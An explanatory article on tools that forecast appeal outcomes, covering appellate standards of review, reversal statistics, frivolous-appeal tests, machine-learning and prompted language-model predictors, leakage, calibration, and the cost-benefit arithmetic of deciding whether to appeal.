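# Tools that predict the outcome of appeals: effects on litigants, access to legal help and judges

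## Appeals, frivolous appeals and the tools that forecast them

An outcome prediction tool is software that estimates the probability of a legal result from records of past cases or from the text of the current case. Researchers have built such tools since the 1970s, and companies now sell some of them to lawyers. Many predict the results of lawsuits at first instance, and others predict the results of appeals. An appeal court usually either affirms the lower ruling, leaving it in place, or reverses it, changing all or part of it.

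Supporters of these tools hope that people who lose a case and see a low estimate will drop hopeless appeals, and that those who cannot afford legal advice will at least get a rough idea of their chances. Critics worry that judges and lawyers will gradually come to follow the forecasts, making courts less likely to depart from past results.

### What an appeal court reviews

According to U.S. Courts, the website of the American federal judiciary, a federal court of appeals works solely from the record of the trial court or agency, without new evidence or witnesses. The appellant (the party who appeals) must show a legal error that affected the decision. Three judges normally sit, and two must agree to overturn a decision. In the year to 30 September 2025, judges decided 76.2% of the appeals that reached a ruling on the merits from written briefs alone, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-10*.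 An appellant in England must similarly show that the decision was wrong, or that a serious procedural or other irregularity made it unjust.

How closely the judges look depends on the standard of review, meaning the degree of deference they owe to whoever decided the point below. Georgetown Law Writing Center's *Identifying and Understanding Standards of Review* (2019) sets out six American standards on a scale from no deference to complete deference. Three of them matter most for appeals from a trial judge:

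- On a pure question of law, such as the meaning of a word in a statute, the appeal judges decide afresh (*de novo*) and give the trial judge's view no weight.
- On a finding of fact by a judge, they step in only if the finding is "clearly erroneous". If the evidence permitted two conclusions, the trial judge's choice stands even where the appeal judges would have chosen the other.
- On a discretionary decision, such as one about the timetable of a case, they ask whether the judge abused that discretion, and they rarely find that the judge did.

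Appeal courts also defer strongly to a jury's findings. The same grievance can therefore have very different prospects depending on how the appellant frames it. An argument that the judge believed the wrong witness will nearly always fail, whereas the appeal court will consider afresh whether the judge applied the wrong legal test to what the witness said. This is why lawyers work hard to present their complaints as errors of law. Many disputes mix law and fact, and in those the parties can also argue about which standard of review applies.

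Deference helps keep reversals rare. According to U.S. Courts' *Table B-5*, which covers the same year, the regional federal courts of appeals reversed in 7.9% of the appeals they decided on the merits. For private civil appeals, excluding those by prisoners, the figure was 11.5% (647 of 5,602). Both figures would be somewhat higher if they included partial reversals, but the table lists appeals "affirmed in part and reversed in part" under affirmed. The rate also depends on the denominator. The courts closed 10,766 private civil appeals that year, more than four in ten of them without a ruling on the merits. Reversals made up about 6% of all the closed appeals, and nearly 13% of the merits decisions if the 543 dismissals are excluded.

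Deference cannot be the whole explanation, though. The federal courts of appeals must take every appeal from a final decision of a trial court, strong or weak, whereas the Supreme Court picks nearly all of its cases from thousands of requests, as Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Courts of Appeals* (2026) explains. Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates* puts the Supreme Court's reversal rate for the term that began in October 2024 at 74.6%. A reversal rate depends heavily on how cases reach a court, so a forecaster who applied one court's rate to the other would be badly wrong. An unusual group of cases can also make a court's rate misleading. The federal appeal court in Washington, D.C., had a reversal rate of 36.1% for the year, but most of the reversals came from a single block of criminal appeals in which the judges reversed 153 times out of 176.

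### What an appeal costs, and who appeals without a lawyer

An appellant usually pays a filing fee, often pays for a transcript, and pays a lawyer to read the record and write the brief. Countries differ more in who pays the winner's expenses. In England the loser generally pays the winner's legal costs, so an appellant who loses may have to pay both sides' lawyers. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers. Under Rule 39, in Counsel Stack's text of the *Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure*, the appellant must also pay costs if the court affirms or dismisses, but these are items such as fees and copying, and are small compared with a lawyer's bill.

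Appeals are uncommon compared with lawsuits. Krafka, Cecil and Lombard (1995), in *Stalking the Increase in the Rate of Federal Civil Appeals*, found that between 1977 and 1993 litigants filed roughly ten federal civil appeals for every hundred civil cases that trial courts closed. They cautioned that nobody could compute the true rate of appeal, because the statistics did not separate judgments that could be appealed from cases that ended in other ways.

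About half of those who do appeal have no lawyer. U.S. Courts' *Table B-19* lists 20,878 unrepresented cases out of 41,824 begun in the federal courts of appeals in the year to 30 September 2025, 9.3% more than the year before. The share varies widely by type of case. The table below shows this share alongside the reversal rates for the same year. The percentages in its first column and the combined figures for prisoners are calculated from the official counts.

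| Type of federal appeal | Filed without a lawyer | Decided on the merits | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner petitions | 88% | 4,681 | 4.4% |
| Civil, US government a party | 48% | 1,363 | 11.4% |
| Bankruptcy | 47% | 648 | 4.3% |
| Private civil | 46% | 5,602 | 11.5% |
| Criminal | 24% | 6,962 | 7.5% |
| Administrative agency | 23% | 2,454 | 6.2% |

Bankruptcy and private civil appellants lack a lawyer about equally often, yet private civil appeals succeeded more than two and a half times as often. The last column therefore doesn't measure how going without a lawyer affects an appeal's chances. Much of the gap between the two types of appeal comes from the Second Circuit, which covers New York. It decided 417 of the 648 bankruptcy appeals and reversed in only one.

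In *Bottom-Rung Appeals*, McAlister (2023) coded more than 11,000 federal appeal decisions from a six-month period. Decisions in appeals by unrepresented people were on average about half as long as those in appeals by people with lawyers, even after allowing for the outcome, whether the court heard oral argument and whether it published the decision.

### Frivolous, weak and tactical appeals

"Frivolous" has a much narrower meaning in law than in everyday use, where people often apply it to any appeal that looks likely to lose. Suppose a court orders a supplier to pay a customer $200,000 for defective machines, and the supplier appeals.

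If the supplier argues only that courts have no authority over companies that have not consented to their authority, the appeal is frivolous. No lawyer could make this argument in good faith, and any competent reader can predict that it will fail.

Suppose instead that the supplier relies on a clause in the contract that limits its liability. The trial judge read the clause against the supplier, other courts have mostly read similar clauses the same way, and no appeal court in that jurisdiction has ruled on this wording. The supplier will probably lose its appeal, but the appeal is arguable and may settle what the wording means.

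Delay can be the motive for an appeal based on either argument. The supplier may appeal because it gains financially from each month it doesn't pay, or because the customer is short of cash and might accept half the sum to end the matter. Such a tactical appeal may have poor or decent prospects. Some rules address delay expressly. The comment to Rule 38 in the Alabama Judicial System's *Alabama Rules of Appellate Procedure*, for example, covers an appeal "brought either for delay or for any frivolous reason".

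The leading American definition of "frivolous" comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Neitzke v. Williams* (1989). Harry Williams, an Indiana prisoner with a brain tumour, sued prison officials without paying court fees, under a statute that let judges dismiss such suits if they were frivolous. He complained that the officials had refused him treatment and had moved him to a worse cell house without a hearing. The Court held that a complaint is frivolous where it "lacks an arguable basis either in law or in fact". It based that test on an earlier ruling, under which an appeal on a matter of law is frivolous when none of its legal points is arguable. The transfer claim was frivolous because prisoners plainly had no legal right to stay in a particular cell house. The medical claim, as written, was too thin to survive an ordinary motion to dismiss, but it was not frivolous, because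 a rational argument might still have supported it. The justices noted that they had themselves agreed to hear cases raising close questions that lower courts had dismissed at the outset, and that calling such claims frivolous would distort the word.

American appeal courts phrase the test for a frivolous appeal in different ways. *Appellate Sanctions Against Lawyers* (Richmond, 2021) collects versions that include a result that is "obvious", arguments "guaranteed to lose" and, in Mississippi, an appellant with "no hope of success". All of them describe an appeal that completely lacks merit. Richmond also quotes a federal appeal court as saying that an appeal can be "weak, indeed almost hopeless, without being frivolous". An appeal should not count as frivolous if it raises a question that no court has yet answered or asks in good faith for a change in the law.

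English judges draw much the same line with the label "totally without merit". In *Wasif v The Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2016), the Court of Appeal explained how a case could be too weak to proceed and still not be totally without merit. The label applies when the judge can see no rational basis on which the claim could succeed, so it is bound to fail. If the claimant has a rational argument but the judge is confident that it is wrong, the claim still fails at that stage but does not get the label. The judges conceded that the boundary is not black and white. They added that a judge should not apply the label when an unrepresented person's papers are confused but the judge suspects that proper presentation might reveal an arguable case. Mental Health Law Online's summary of an earlier immigration case, *R (Razgar) v SSHD* (2003), reports a similar distinction. A minister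 could not certify a claim as manifestly unfounded merely because it was very likely to fail; it had to be bound to fail.

Prediction software produces percentages, but none of these tests includes a probability below which an appeal is frivolous. If a tool correctly gives each of a hundred appeals a 5% chance of success, about five will succeed. A court that treated all hundred as frivolous would penalise about five appellants who were right.

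### Filters that courts already use

Legal systems screened appeals long before there was software to do it. England does so mainly by requiring permission, which most appellants need under *The Civil Procedure Rules 1998* (1998). On a first appeal, a judge may give permission only if the appeal "would have a real prospect of success" or there is some other compelling reason to hear it. In appeals to the High Court and the county court, someone refused permission on paper can normally ask for a hearing, but a judge who finds the application totally without merit can rule that out.

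The American federal courts have no general permission stage for appeals from final decisions, but many prisoners who challenge their convictions or detention need a certificate of appealability, and people who ask to proceed without paying fees face the frivolousness screen from *Neitzke*. For everyone else, much of the screening comes from cost. The Supreme Court reasoned in *Neitzke* that the cost of suing and the fear of sanctions deter most baseless claims by paying litigants, and deter arguable claims far less often.

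After finding an appeal frivolous, a federal appeal court can use Federal Rule 38 to award the other side damages, including lawyers' fees, and up to double costs. A separate statute lets courts penalise lawyers personally for multiplying proceedings "unreasonably and vexatiously". Judges use these powers sparingly, partly because they fear deterring people with real grievances. Richmond cites a count from Louisiana, where courts granted fewer than one in ten requests for such sanctions over thirty years, an average of under three awards a year.

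A court can also require money in advance. English judges may order some appellants to provide security for costs, a sum to cover the respondent's costs if the appeal fails, and American trial judges may require a bond for the costs of an appeal. Security protects the respondent if the appellant cannot pay, but it can also stop a poor appellant with a good case, so judges have reason to be careful with it.

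Finally, courts sort appeals internally. According to McAlister, federal appeal judges give full attention to cases they consider important, while staff lawyers draft most decisions in routine cases for judges to approve.

### The tools, by user

The phrase "outcome prediction" covers products that work quite differently and reach different people.

Lawyers are the main customers for these tools. Lex Machina, launched in 2010 and now owned by the legal publisher LexisNexis, estimates, among other things, how likely a judge is to grant a particular kind of motion. Westlaw and Bloomberg Law sell similar analytics, and smaller firms concentrate on one field, as Blue J does with tax. Much of what these companies sell is closer to counting past rulings than to forecasting new ones. It shows how often a judge has ruled each way, and the lawyer decides whether the present case is similar. McBride's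 *The impact of data-driven legal technologies*, written soon after ChatGPT was released, found very few commercial products that offered to predict the judgments themselves.

Researchers build models mostly to find out whether rulings can be predicted, and from what evidence. This research dates back to 1974, when Ejan Mackaay and Pierre Robillard forecast Canadian tax rulings by comparing each new dispute with the most similar old ones. Later teams have modelled decisions of the US Supreme Court, the European Court of Human Rights and French appeal courts, among others. Few litigants see these research models, although some have become commercial products. Most published accuracy figures come from the research models.

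Some tools serve judges and court administrators. McBride mentions software that helps court staff sort incoming cases by importance, and notes that senior judges in England and Wales have endorsed using prediction systems. When a court uses a prediction system, it receives forecasts of its own decisions, and a litigant may not know that these forecasts exist.

Guided tools for the public are rarer, partly because there is little money in building software for people who cannot afford lawyers. A law school clinic at Duquesne University in Pittsburgh developed one that asks people in child support cases a series of questions and works out whether they have a meritorious ground of appeal under Pennsylvania law. It appears to apply fixed rules that its designers wrote rather than learning from past results, so it doesn't estimate their odds of winning.

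General chatbots such as ChatGPT were not built to forecast appeals, but anyone can describe a lost case to one and ask, "Will I win on appeal?" A chatbot composes its reply from patterns in its training text, sometimes with the help of a web search. Any percentage it gives may not be based on a count of similar appeals. Chatbots and professional products are also not sharply separate, since McBride reports that by February 2023 at least fourteen legal technology companies had announced products using OpenAI's GPT models, which also power ChatGPT. For someone without a lawyer, the practical difference is that a chatbot can give an opinion on the appeal and, a minute later, draft the papers to file it.

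## How a tool estimates the chance that an appeal succeeds

Developers usually build a tool that learns from past appeals by collecting old rulings, labeling how each appeal ended, turning each case into numbers, training a model on those numbers, and testing it on later cases. The tool then estimates the probability that a new appeal will succeed. The developers' choices determine what that percentage means, but the person who sees it may learn nothing about those choices.

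In an early large test on ordinary appeals, *Using deep learning to predict outcomes of legal appeals* (2022), de Menezes-Neto and Clementino tried to forecast the outcomes of appeals from the federal small claims courts of north-eastern Brazil. Most people who sue in these courts are poor, and about two-thirds of the cases concern social security or assistance benefits. A panel of three judges hears each appeal.

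### From old rulings to a probability

The researchers could collect 3,128,292 lawsuits because the Brazilian courts had handled these cases electronically for years. Roughly a quarter had gone to an appeal panel, and cleaning the data left 765,602 appeals with a usable result.

Few countries make it easy to match a first ruling to the ruling on appeal. *AppellateGen* (2026), a test set for software that drafts appeal judgments, started with 4,706,987 Chinese judgments from an official website that does not link the two. Matching them by case number and party names left 7,351 pairs, because many cases had never gone to appeal, many appeals had ended in mediation or withdrawal, and doubtful matches were discarded. A model trained on such pairs would have no data on appeals that people settled or gave up. This is a selection effect, meaning that recorded results do not represent all disputes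 because only some reach a ruling.

Court clerks in Brazil had sometimes recorded the result of an appeal wrongly or not at all. The researchers therefore compared three sources (the case's electronic record, the name of the file containing the panel's ruling, and set phrases in the ruling itself) and accepted a result only if two of them agreed. They counted a lower court's ruling as reversed if the panel accepted at least one of the appellant's arguments and changed the ruling. By this definition, the panels affirmed 79% of the time. The definition makes sense in Brazil, where even a partial win spares the appellant from paying the other side's legal expenses. However, a forecast of 30% would then mean a 30% chance of at least a partial win, which might be small.

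A tool can be trained on the outcome of each argument in an appeal as well as the outcome of the whole appeal. *A Grammar of French Civil Cassation* (2026) presents a dataset from France's highest civil court, which rejected 67.5% of civil appeals between 2016 and 2025. The dataset contains 121,536 pairs, each matching a ground of appeal with the court's reasons for accepting or rejecting it. A tool trained on this kind of data could in principle estimate which of an appellant's arguments is most likely to succeed.

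A prediction tool turns each case into a set of features, which are measurable properties of the case. Early models used a few features that people had coded by hand. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) describes a contest from the early 2000s in which Theodore Ruger and colleagues gave their model six features, including the issue, the lower court and the types of party. The model correctly predicted 75% of the outcomes in a US Supreme Court term, while legal experts correctly predicted 59%.

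Newer models work from the text itself. In Brazil, the only input was the full text of the first ruling. The researchers first trained language models on general Portuguese by having them guess missing or following words. They then continued the training on all 3.1 million first rulings, including those nobody had appealed. A model trained this way converts a document into a long list of numbers, and documents with similar content get similar lists. Because 86% of the rulings were too long for the standard version of one model, the researchers split them into pieces for that model and built another that could process far more text at once.

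During training, the model guesses the outcome of each past appeal, and a program compares the guess with the label and adjusts the model's internal settings to reduce the error. Training in Brazil used 612,961 appeals. Nobody enters rules of law, so the model learns whatever patterns in the wording of first rulings tend to go with reversal, whether or not a lawyer would consider them relevant.

To test the models on later cases, the researchers sorted the appeals by the date of the panel's decision. They trained the models on the oldest 80%, which ran to March 2018, and split the rest at random into a set for tuning and a set of 76,299 appeals for the final test.

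The model's last layer produces a number between 0 and 1. For two of their three models, the Brazilian researchers treated anything above 0.49 as a forecast of one result and anything below as a forecast of the other. A product might display the number or only the predicted result. If it displays 0.2, the user will read it as a 20% chance of success, which is justified only if somebody has checked that about 20% of appeals with that score succeed.

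### Prompted language models

A chatbot user skips most of these steps and describes the task in words to a model that is already trained. Some researchers build forecasting systems this way too, chaining several instructions together. *Vichara* (Nair and Anish, 2026) does this for appeals in India's Supreme Court and high courts.

Vichara starts with a small trained model that sorts the sentences of a case document by function, such as facts, arguments, precedents, the lower court's ruling or the present court's ruling. A general language model does the rest. It extracts who is appealing and what they want, then breaks the document into "decision points", each recording one legal issue, who decided it and how. The system keeps the points that the court hearing the appeal decided, summarises that court's ruling, and compares the summary with what the appellant asked for. It then outputs "granted"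 or "dismissed", with an explanation under fixed headings.

Vichara achieved an F1 score of 81.5 out of 100 on 3,044 appeals using GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. F1 combines the share of the system's forecasts of a given result that are right with the share of cases with that result that it identifies. Three practising advocates rated its explanations highly. Because Vichara relies on prompting, it doesn't need hundreds of thousands of labelled appeals. But Nair and Anish acknowledge that results can change with how the instructions are worded, and the system doesn't give a probability.

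The wording of the question also matters because a chatbot may assess who should win the appeal when the user wants a prediction of what the judges will do. *Judge AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a GPT model decided several versions of a criminal appeal. Its decisions followed precedent, and making the defendant more or less sympathetic had no significant effect. Real judges given the same materials were more likely to affirm the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant. A model that decides cases strictly by precedent could therefore be poor at predicting how judges will decide them.

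### Leakage

Vichara's score is little evidence of how well it can forecast, because its input is a document from the decided appeal. Several of its steps gather what the appeal court determined, and one picks out the final sentence in which that court gives its ruling. Recovering a result from a judgment is useful for labelling an archive, but the judgment does not exist yet when somebody is deciding whether to appeal.

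Researchers call this flaw leakage. In testing, the model sees information that did not exist when the forecast would have been needed. Leakage is often harder to spot than it is in Vichara. *TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* (2025), another Indian project, asks its model to predict the result from the facts of the case alone. Whether this avoids leakage depends on who wrote the facts down. In *Does Lawyering Matter?*, Tippett, Alexander and colleagues report the objection that judges select the facts in an opinion to fit the decision they have reached. When researchers tried similar methods on documents written by people without lawyers, the predictions were poor. Tippett and colleagues instead used the parties' briefs, which are written before the decision, from 444 American employment cases at first instance. The precedents cited in the briefs were the best guide to who would win.

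Dates can also leak information about outcomes to the model. Many researchers set aside a random fifth of their cases for testing. De Menezes-Neto and Clementino object that the law changes over time, so two similar cases are more likely to end alike if courts decide them around the same time. A model trained on some appeals from 2019 and tested on others from that year can learn from changes in the law that no forecaster in 2018 could have known about. They avoid this by splitting their cases by date. Stiglitz goes further and withholds from the model how long the Supreme Court took to decide each case, because a long wait may be a sign that the justices disagree. A general language model's training text may also include news of the decision it is supposed to forecast, so a fair test needs cases decided after that text was gathered.

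Whether a piece of information counts as leakage depends on who needs the forecast. Stiglitz's model uses the questions that justices ask at the oral hearing. A party considering a settlement after the hearing could legitimately use the model's forecast, but the forecast comes months too late for a party deciding whether to appeal. The Brazilian models avoid this problem because they use the first ruling, which the losing party already has at that point. However, they ignore the arguments the appellant plans to make, which, as the previous section explained, can change an appeal's prospects considerably.

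### How good the Brazilian forecasts were

For comparison, de Menezes-Neto and Clementino had five judges and 17 clerks from the same court system forecast the outcomes of 690 of the appeals, again from the first ruling alone. These forecasters had 11 years' experience on average.

Because panels affirm so often, the share of correct forecasts would have been a poor way to compare them. The researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) instead. It runs from -1 to 1, and 0 means no better than chance. Its formula uses all four combinations of forecast and result:

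MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN)]

Here TP is the number of appeals correctly forecast to succeed, FP the number wrongly forecast to succeed, TN the number correctly forecast to fail, and FN the number wrongly forecast to fail. The best model scored 0.3688 and the experts scored 0.1253. All three models scored above 0.226, the upper end of the experts' 99% confidence interval.

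An invented example gives a better idea of what 0.37 means in practice. Suppose that 1,000 people are thinking of appealing, and that 210 of them would succeed, as in Brazil. A tool sorts them as follows:

| | Would succeed | Would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool forecasts success | 107 | 108 | 215 |
| Tool forecasts failure | 103 | 682 | 785 |
| Total | 210 | 790 | 1,000 |

The formula gives an MCC of 61,850 divided by about 167,331, or 0.37. The tool is right in 107 + 682 = 789 of the 1,000 cases, an accuracy of 78.9%. Someone who told all 1,000 people "you will lose", with no information about any of them, would be right 790 times, an accuracy of 79.0%, but their MCC would count as 0.

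The tool's forecasts are still informative. Overall, 21% of appeals succeed, but the rate is about 50% among people with a favourable forecast and about 13% among those with an unfavourable one. A random selection of 215 people would include about 45 future winners. The same number chosen by experts with an MCC of 0.125 would include about 66, and the 215 chosen by the tool include 107. But the tool also wrongly predicts defeat for 103 people, nearly half of all the winners. If they decided not to appeal because of the forecast, nobody would find out that it was wrong.

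The comparison with the experts is limited because each appeal went to only one of them, and none saw the case file or the grounds of appeal, as judges and lawyers normally would. The result supports the narrower conclusion that the wording of a first ruling contains clues about the appeal that experienced readers mostly miss. The social security institute is also the main litigant in these courts, and appeals may be harder to forecast where disputes are less repetitive. The models did not get worse over the two years of test cases, but nobody was using their forecasts to choose which appeals to bring in that period.

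### Later work on appeals

Since then, researchers have made more progress in extracting information from legal text and reporting how reliable their estimated probabilities are than in helping someone who has just lost a case.

*The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) combined the two approaches described above. A language model extracted the facts from French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate, and conventional classifiers then predicted the arrangement (mother, father or shared). A model trained on thousands of judges together reached an F1 of 82.63%. Models trained on a single judge's rulings did better, with the best reaching 92.85%, but they did not transfer well to other judges. The higher figure probably overstates how well the method works, because the best result among many models is partly due to luck. The facts also came from the appeal rulings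 themselves, so the problem of selective fact-writing applies here too. The models predicted where the child would live, not whether the appeal court would change the first ruling.

Stiglitz fine-tuned a large open language model on US Supreme Court cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms and tested it on the 2024 term, where it predicted 82% of the cases correctly. Always forecasting "reverse" would have scored 73%, and a website that pools predictions from people who follow the Court scored 76%. Those people were better at predicting individual justices' votes, getting about 80% right against the model's 74%. Stiglitz urges some caution because the term had fewer than sixty cases, so the model's lead over always forecasting "reverse" was about five cases.

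Prompted models have reached similar scores on the same court. Stiglitz cites work by Amit Haim and colleagues in which general models correctly predicted between 76% and 82% of the 2023 term's cases. But beSpacific's *Predicting the Court*, a summary of an article on language models as Supreme Court forecasters, reports that the usual measures overstated the models' ability. Much of their success in predicting individual justices reflected the Court's familiar ideological line-up, and they forecast too many ideological splits in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow technical grounds.

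None of these studies repeats the Brazilian design, which used a large number of ordinary appeals, took only the first ruling as input and tested its predictions on later cases. The Supreme Court studies cover a few dozen unusual cases a year. For a losing party in an ordinary court, the 2022 result remains the most relevant.

### Which cases are predictable at all

The best recent evidence on ordinary disputes comes from trial courts. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) studied 102,721 American civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 states. Each time someone filed a document, they produced a new forecast of the probabilities that the plaintiff would win, the plaintiff would lose, or the parties would settle.

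A language model answered a fixed set of questions about each document. The researchers also found the 10, 50 and 1,000 earlier cases most similar to the current one and recorded how often plaintiffs had won them. These win rates were the strongest predictors, ahead of the type of party and the amount claimed. Information about the judge and the law firms added little. To keep the outcome out of the model's inputs, the researchers removed the document that ended each case and everything filed on or after its date. They compared each case only with cases that had finished before it began, and tested the model on the most recent fifth of cases.

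The model forecast the right result for 61% of documents. Always choosing settlement, the most common result in the test cases, would have been right for 45%. The model's accuracy varied widely with its confidence. When it gave the plaintiff a more than 90% chance of winning, it was right 97% of the time, and when it gave a more than 90% chance of losing, it was right 95% of the time. Only about one document in twenty received such a confident forecast. For probabilities in the middle of the range, the model was right about half the time.

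Lera and colleagues then asked whether more information would help with the uncertain cases. They measured uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each result. H is 0 when one result is certain and about 1.10 when all three are equally likely. A forecast of 70%, 20% and 10% gives about 0.80. They compared the full model with a simpler one that used only basic facts, such as the area of law and the type of party. Overall, the simpler model was nearly as good, at 58%.

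The extra information helped in the clear cases. In the most predictable fifteenth of documents, the two models rarely disagreed, but when they did, the full model was right 90% of the time and the simple one 2%. In the least predictable fifteenth, they disagreed on 45% of documents and were right about equally often. Forecasts also became no more certain as documents accumulated, once the researchers adjusted for how long each case would eventually run. The law may be unsettled in the less predictable cases, or the deciding facts may never reach the public file, but the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

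Two problems limit how far a litigant could rely on such a tool. The model's accuracy fell to 54% when the researchers trained it on cases from some states and tested it on cases from others. The researchers also had to count dismissals as losses for the plaintiff, but many private settlements appear in court records only as dismissals, so some plaintiffs recorded as losing will have received money.

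### Why calibration matters more than accuracy

A tool's forecasts are well calibrated if their percentages match results. For example, about 20% of the appeals given a 20% chance should succeed. Researchers check this by grouping forecasts by stated probability and comparing the probabilities in each group with how often the predicted outcome occurred. The average gap, weighted by the size of each group, is the expected calibration error. Stiglitz's model had an error of 0.058 on justices' votes, so its probabilities were off by about six percentage points on average.

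Stiglitz also reports a Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, counting a vote to reverse as 1 and a vote to affirm as 0. Lower scores are better. The model scored 0.17, against 0.35 for predicting with certainty that every vote would be to reverse. A stronger baseline, giving every vote the term's actual reversal rate of 65%, would have scored about 0.23.

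A tool's accuracy is nearly useless to a person deciding whether to appeal. The supplier from the previous section has been ordered to pay $200,000. If an appeal would cost $30,000 and success would wipe out the debt, appealing is worthwhile on financial grounds alone when the chance of success is above 15%. Suppose one tool estimates that chance at 5% and another at 25%. Both predict defeat, so both count as accurate if the appeal fails, even though only the second estimate is a reason to appeal. Where four appeals in five fail, most of the estimates that matter will be below 50%, and a measure of accuracy counts all of those as the same forecast.

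A good tool needs to separate stronger appeals from weaker ones as well as being calibrated. A tool that gave every Brazilian appellant 21% would be almost perfectly calibrated but would help nobody decide whether to appeal. MCC measures this separation after the probabilities have been reduced to yes or no. Overall calibration can also hide errors for particular groups. A tool could underestimate the chances of American private civil appeals and overestimate those of bankruptcy appeals, which succeed less often, and still look well calibrated on both together.

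Language models prompted for probabilities have been poorly calibrated, although the newest are better. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested several on 300 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. All were overconfident, with calibration errors from 12 to nearly 40 percentage points. Only Claude Opus 4.5 did better than giving every question the same base rate. The worst calibrated was a version of GPT-5.2 set to reason at length.

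A year later, *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) reported better results on whether cancer drug trials would be completed. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini all beat the base rate without any correction, but DeepSeek did not. It answered 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials, and when the researchers repeated the questions, its answer switched between those extremes for about one trial in five. The researchers corrected much of the error with Platt scaling, a statistical method that maps a model's stated probabilities onto observed results. Neither test involved law, so the errors on appeals could be larger or smaller. Platt scaling also requires a set of past forecasts with known results, which a person asking a chatbot about one lost case doesn't have. That person can do little more than ask several times and see whether the number changes.

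### Checking what vendors claim

Published studies sometimes report accuracy or F1 scores above 90%, but McBride notes that systems usually score much lower when tested in sound experiments. She adds that outsiders rely heavily on what sellers say to understand what commercial products can do.

An accuracy figure such as "90% accurate" could be true but useless to a buyer. In the US regional federal courts of appeals, with a reversal rate of 7.9%, predicting "not reversed" every time would have been right in about 92% of merits decisions. A tool with 90% accuracy on the same appeals would have done worse. To judge a vendor's claim, a buyer would need to know which appeals the vendor tested the tool on, whether courts decided them after the training data ended, what information the tool received, how often the most common outcome occurred, and how closely the results matched the stated probabilities.

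Outsiders can test a tool without the vendor's help by publishing its forecasts before the court rules. National Law Review published a small test of this kind on *Chatrie v. United States*, a Supreme Court case about police use of phone location data. After the oral argument, lawyers gave the same papers to three commercial products, CoCounsel, Harvey and Protégé, and asked each to simulate the decision. All three forecast a reversal, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2. The lawyers published the forecasts while the case was pending, so nobody could adjust them after the ruling.

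One case cannot show how accurate a product is, particularly at a court that usually reverses. Even with sixty cases, a measured accuracy of 82% would have a margin of error of about ten points. A law firm with a large practice could run a bigger test on its own closed appeals, using only the papers that existed when each client had to decide. It would first have to cut the product off from any legal database, because otherwise the product might look up the results.

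## How a forecast changes the decision to appeal

Someone who has lost a case and trusts a forecast still has to decide whether the odds are good enough to appeal. That depends on what they could win and what the appeal would cost, so two people with the same forecast can sensibly make opposite choices.

### When an appeal is worth bringing

Let p be the chance that the appeal succeeds, B the gain if it does, C the appellant's own costs, and L the costs that an appellant who loses owes the other side. The appellant pays C whatever happens, but pays L only if the appeal fails, which has a chance of 1 − p. On purely financial grounds, an appeal is worth bringing when

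pB − (1 − p)L − C > 0, or equivalently p > (C + L) / (B + L)

Suppose that success is worth 10,000, that the appellant's own costs are 500 and that losing adds another 1,000. The appellant gains on average if the chance of success is above 13.6% (1,500 divided by 11,000). An appeal with a 20% chance will probably fail, but it is worth 700 on average (2,000 − 800 − 500). With a 10% chance, the appellant would lose 400 on average (1,000 − 900 − 500).

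The threshold moves a long way when the costs change. In every row of this table, success is worth 10,000.

| Situation | C | L | Value of delay | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loser owes modest costs | 500 | 1,000 | 0 | 13.6% |
| Each side pays its own lawyer | 500 | 0 | 0 | 5.0% |
| Loser owes heavy costs | 500 | 5,000 | 0 | 36.7% |
| No fee, and nothing owed on losing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Modest costs, but delay is valuable | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.5% |

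The rule is based on average outcomes, so it suits an insurer with thousands of cases better than a person with one. Someone who could not pay the rent after losing 1,500 may reasonably want a better chance than 13.6%. Some gains, such as time with a child, also have no obvious monetary value.

Even so, the rule helps interpret court statistics. De Menezes-Neto and Clementino treat the 79% failure rate in the Brazilian small claims courts as a sign that many appeals are unnecessary. But with the costs in the first row of the table, an appellant with the average 21% chance of success could expect to gain about 810 by appealing, so a high failure rate does not by itself show that most appellants made a bad decision.

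### Who stops and who starts

A forecast changes the decision to appeal only if it moves a person's estimate of their chance of winning across the threshold. If the threshold is 13.6%, someone who expected a 60% chance should drop the appeal after seeing a forecast of 8%, and someone who expected 5% should appeal after seeing 20%. Someone who expected 60% and sees 20% was far too optimistic but should still appeal.

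The number of appeals can therefore go up or down. Litigants overrate their chances more often than they underrate them, as the next section describes, which pushes the number down. But the people who could start appealing may greatly outnumber those who could stop. De Menezes-Neto and Clementino report that for every 1,000 Brazilian cases that were appealed, about 3,000 were not, mainly because appealing is expensive. If forecasts persuaded 300 of the 1,000 appellants to stop and 300 of the 3,000 others to start, the number of appeals would stay the same, but the appeals would probably be stronger.

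Comparing the number of appeals before and after a tool arrives would be a poor way to measure its effect, because other things also change that number. Krafka and colleagues found that American federal civil appeals nearly tripled between 1977 and 1993 mainly because the number of lawsuits grew. An official committee concluded that litigants had become keener to appeal, but Krafka and colleagues found no general increase in the rate of appeal, although it had risen in prisoner cases and, to a lesser extent, civil rights cases. Rates also differ widely between types of case, so a change in the mix of lawsuits could easily look like the effect of a forecast. In 1985, social security and benefit repayment cases made up nearly 32% of the civil cases that federal trial courts closed but only 5% of the appeals.

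### When a low forecast does not deter

If filing is free and the loser owes nothing, any chance of winning makes an appeal financially worthwhile. A 1% chance of winning 10,000 is worth 100, so even a perfectly accurate forecast of 1% gives the appellant no financial reason to stop. Fee waivers bring some poor appellants close to this position. Poverty does too, because an order to pay the other side's costs has little force against someone who has no money. The time and worry involved may then be the only deterrents.

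Chatbots also reduce the cost of appealing. If each side pays its own lawyer and winning is worth 10,000, cutting the appellant's costs from 500 to 50 lowers the minimum chance of success that makes an appeal financially worthwhile from 5% to 0.5%. Software that gives someone a discouraging estimate can therefore also lower their costs enough to make the appeal worthwhile.

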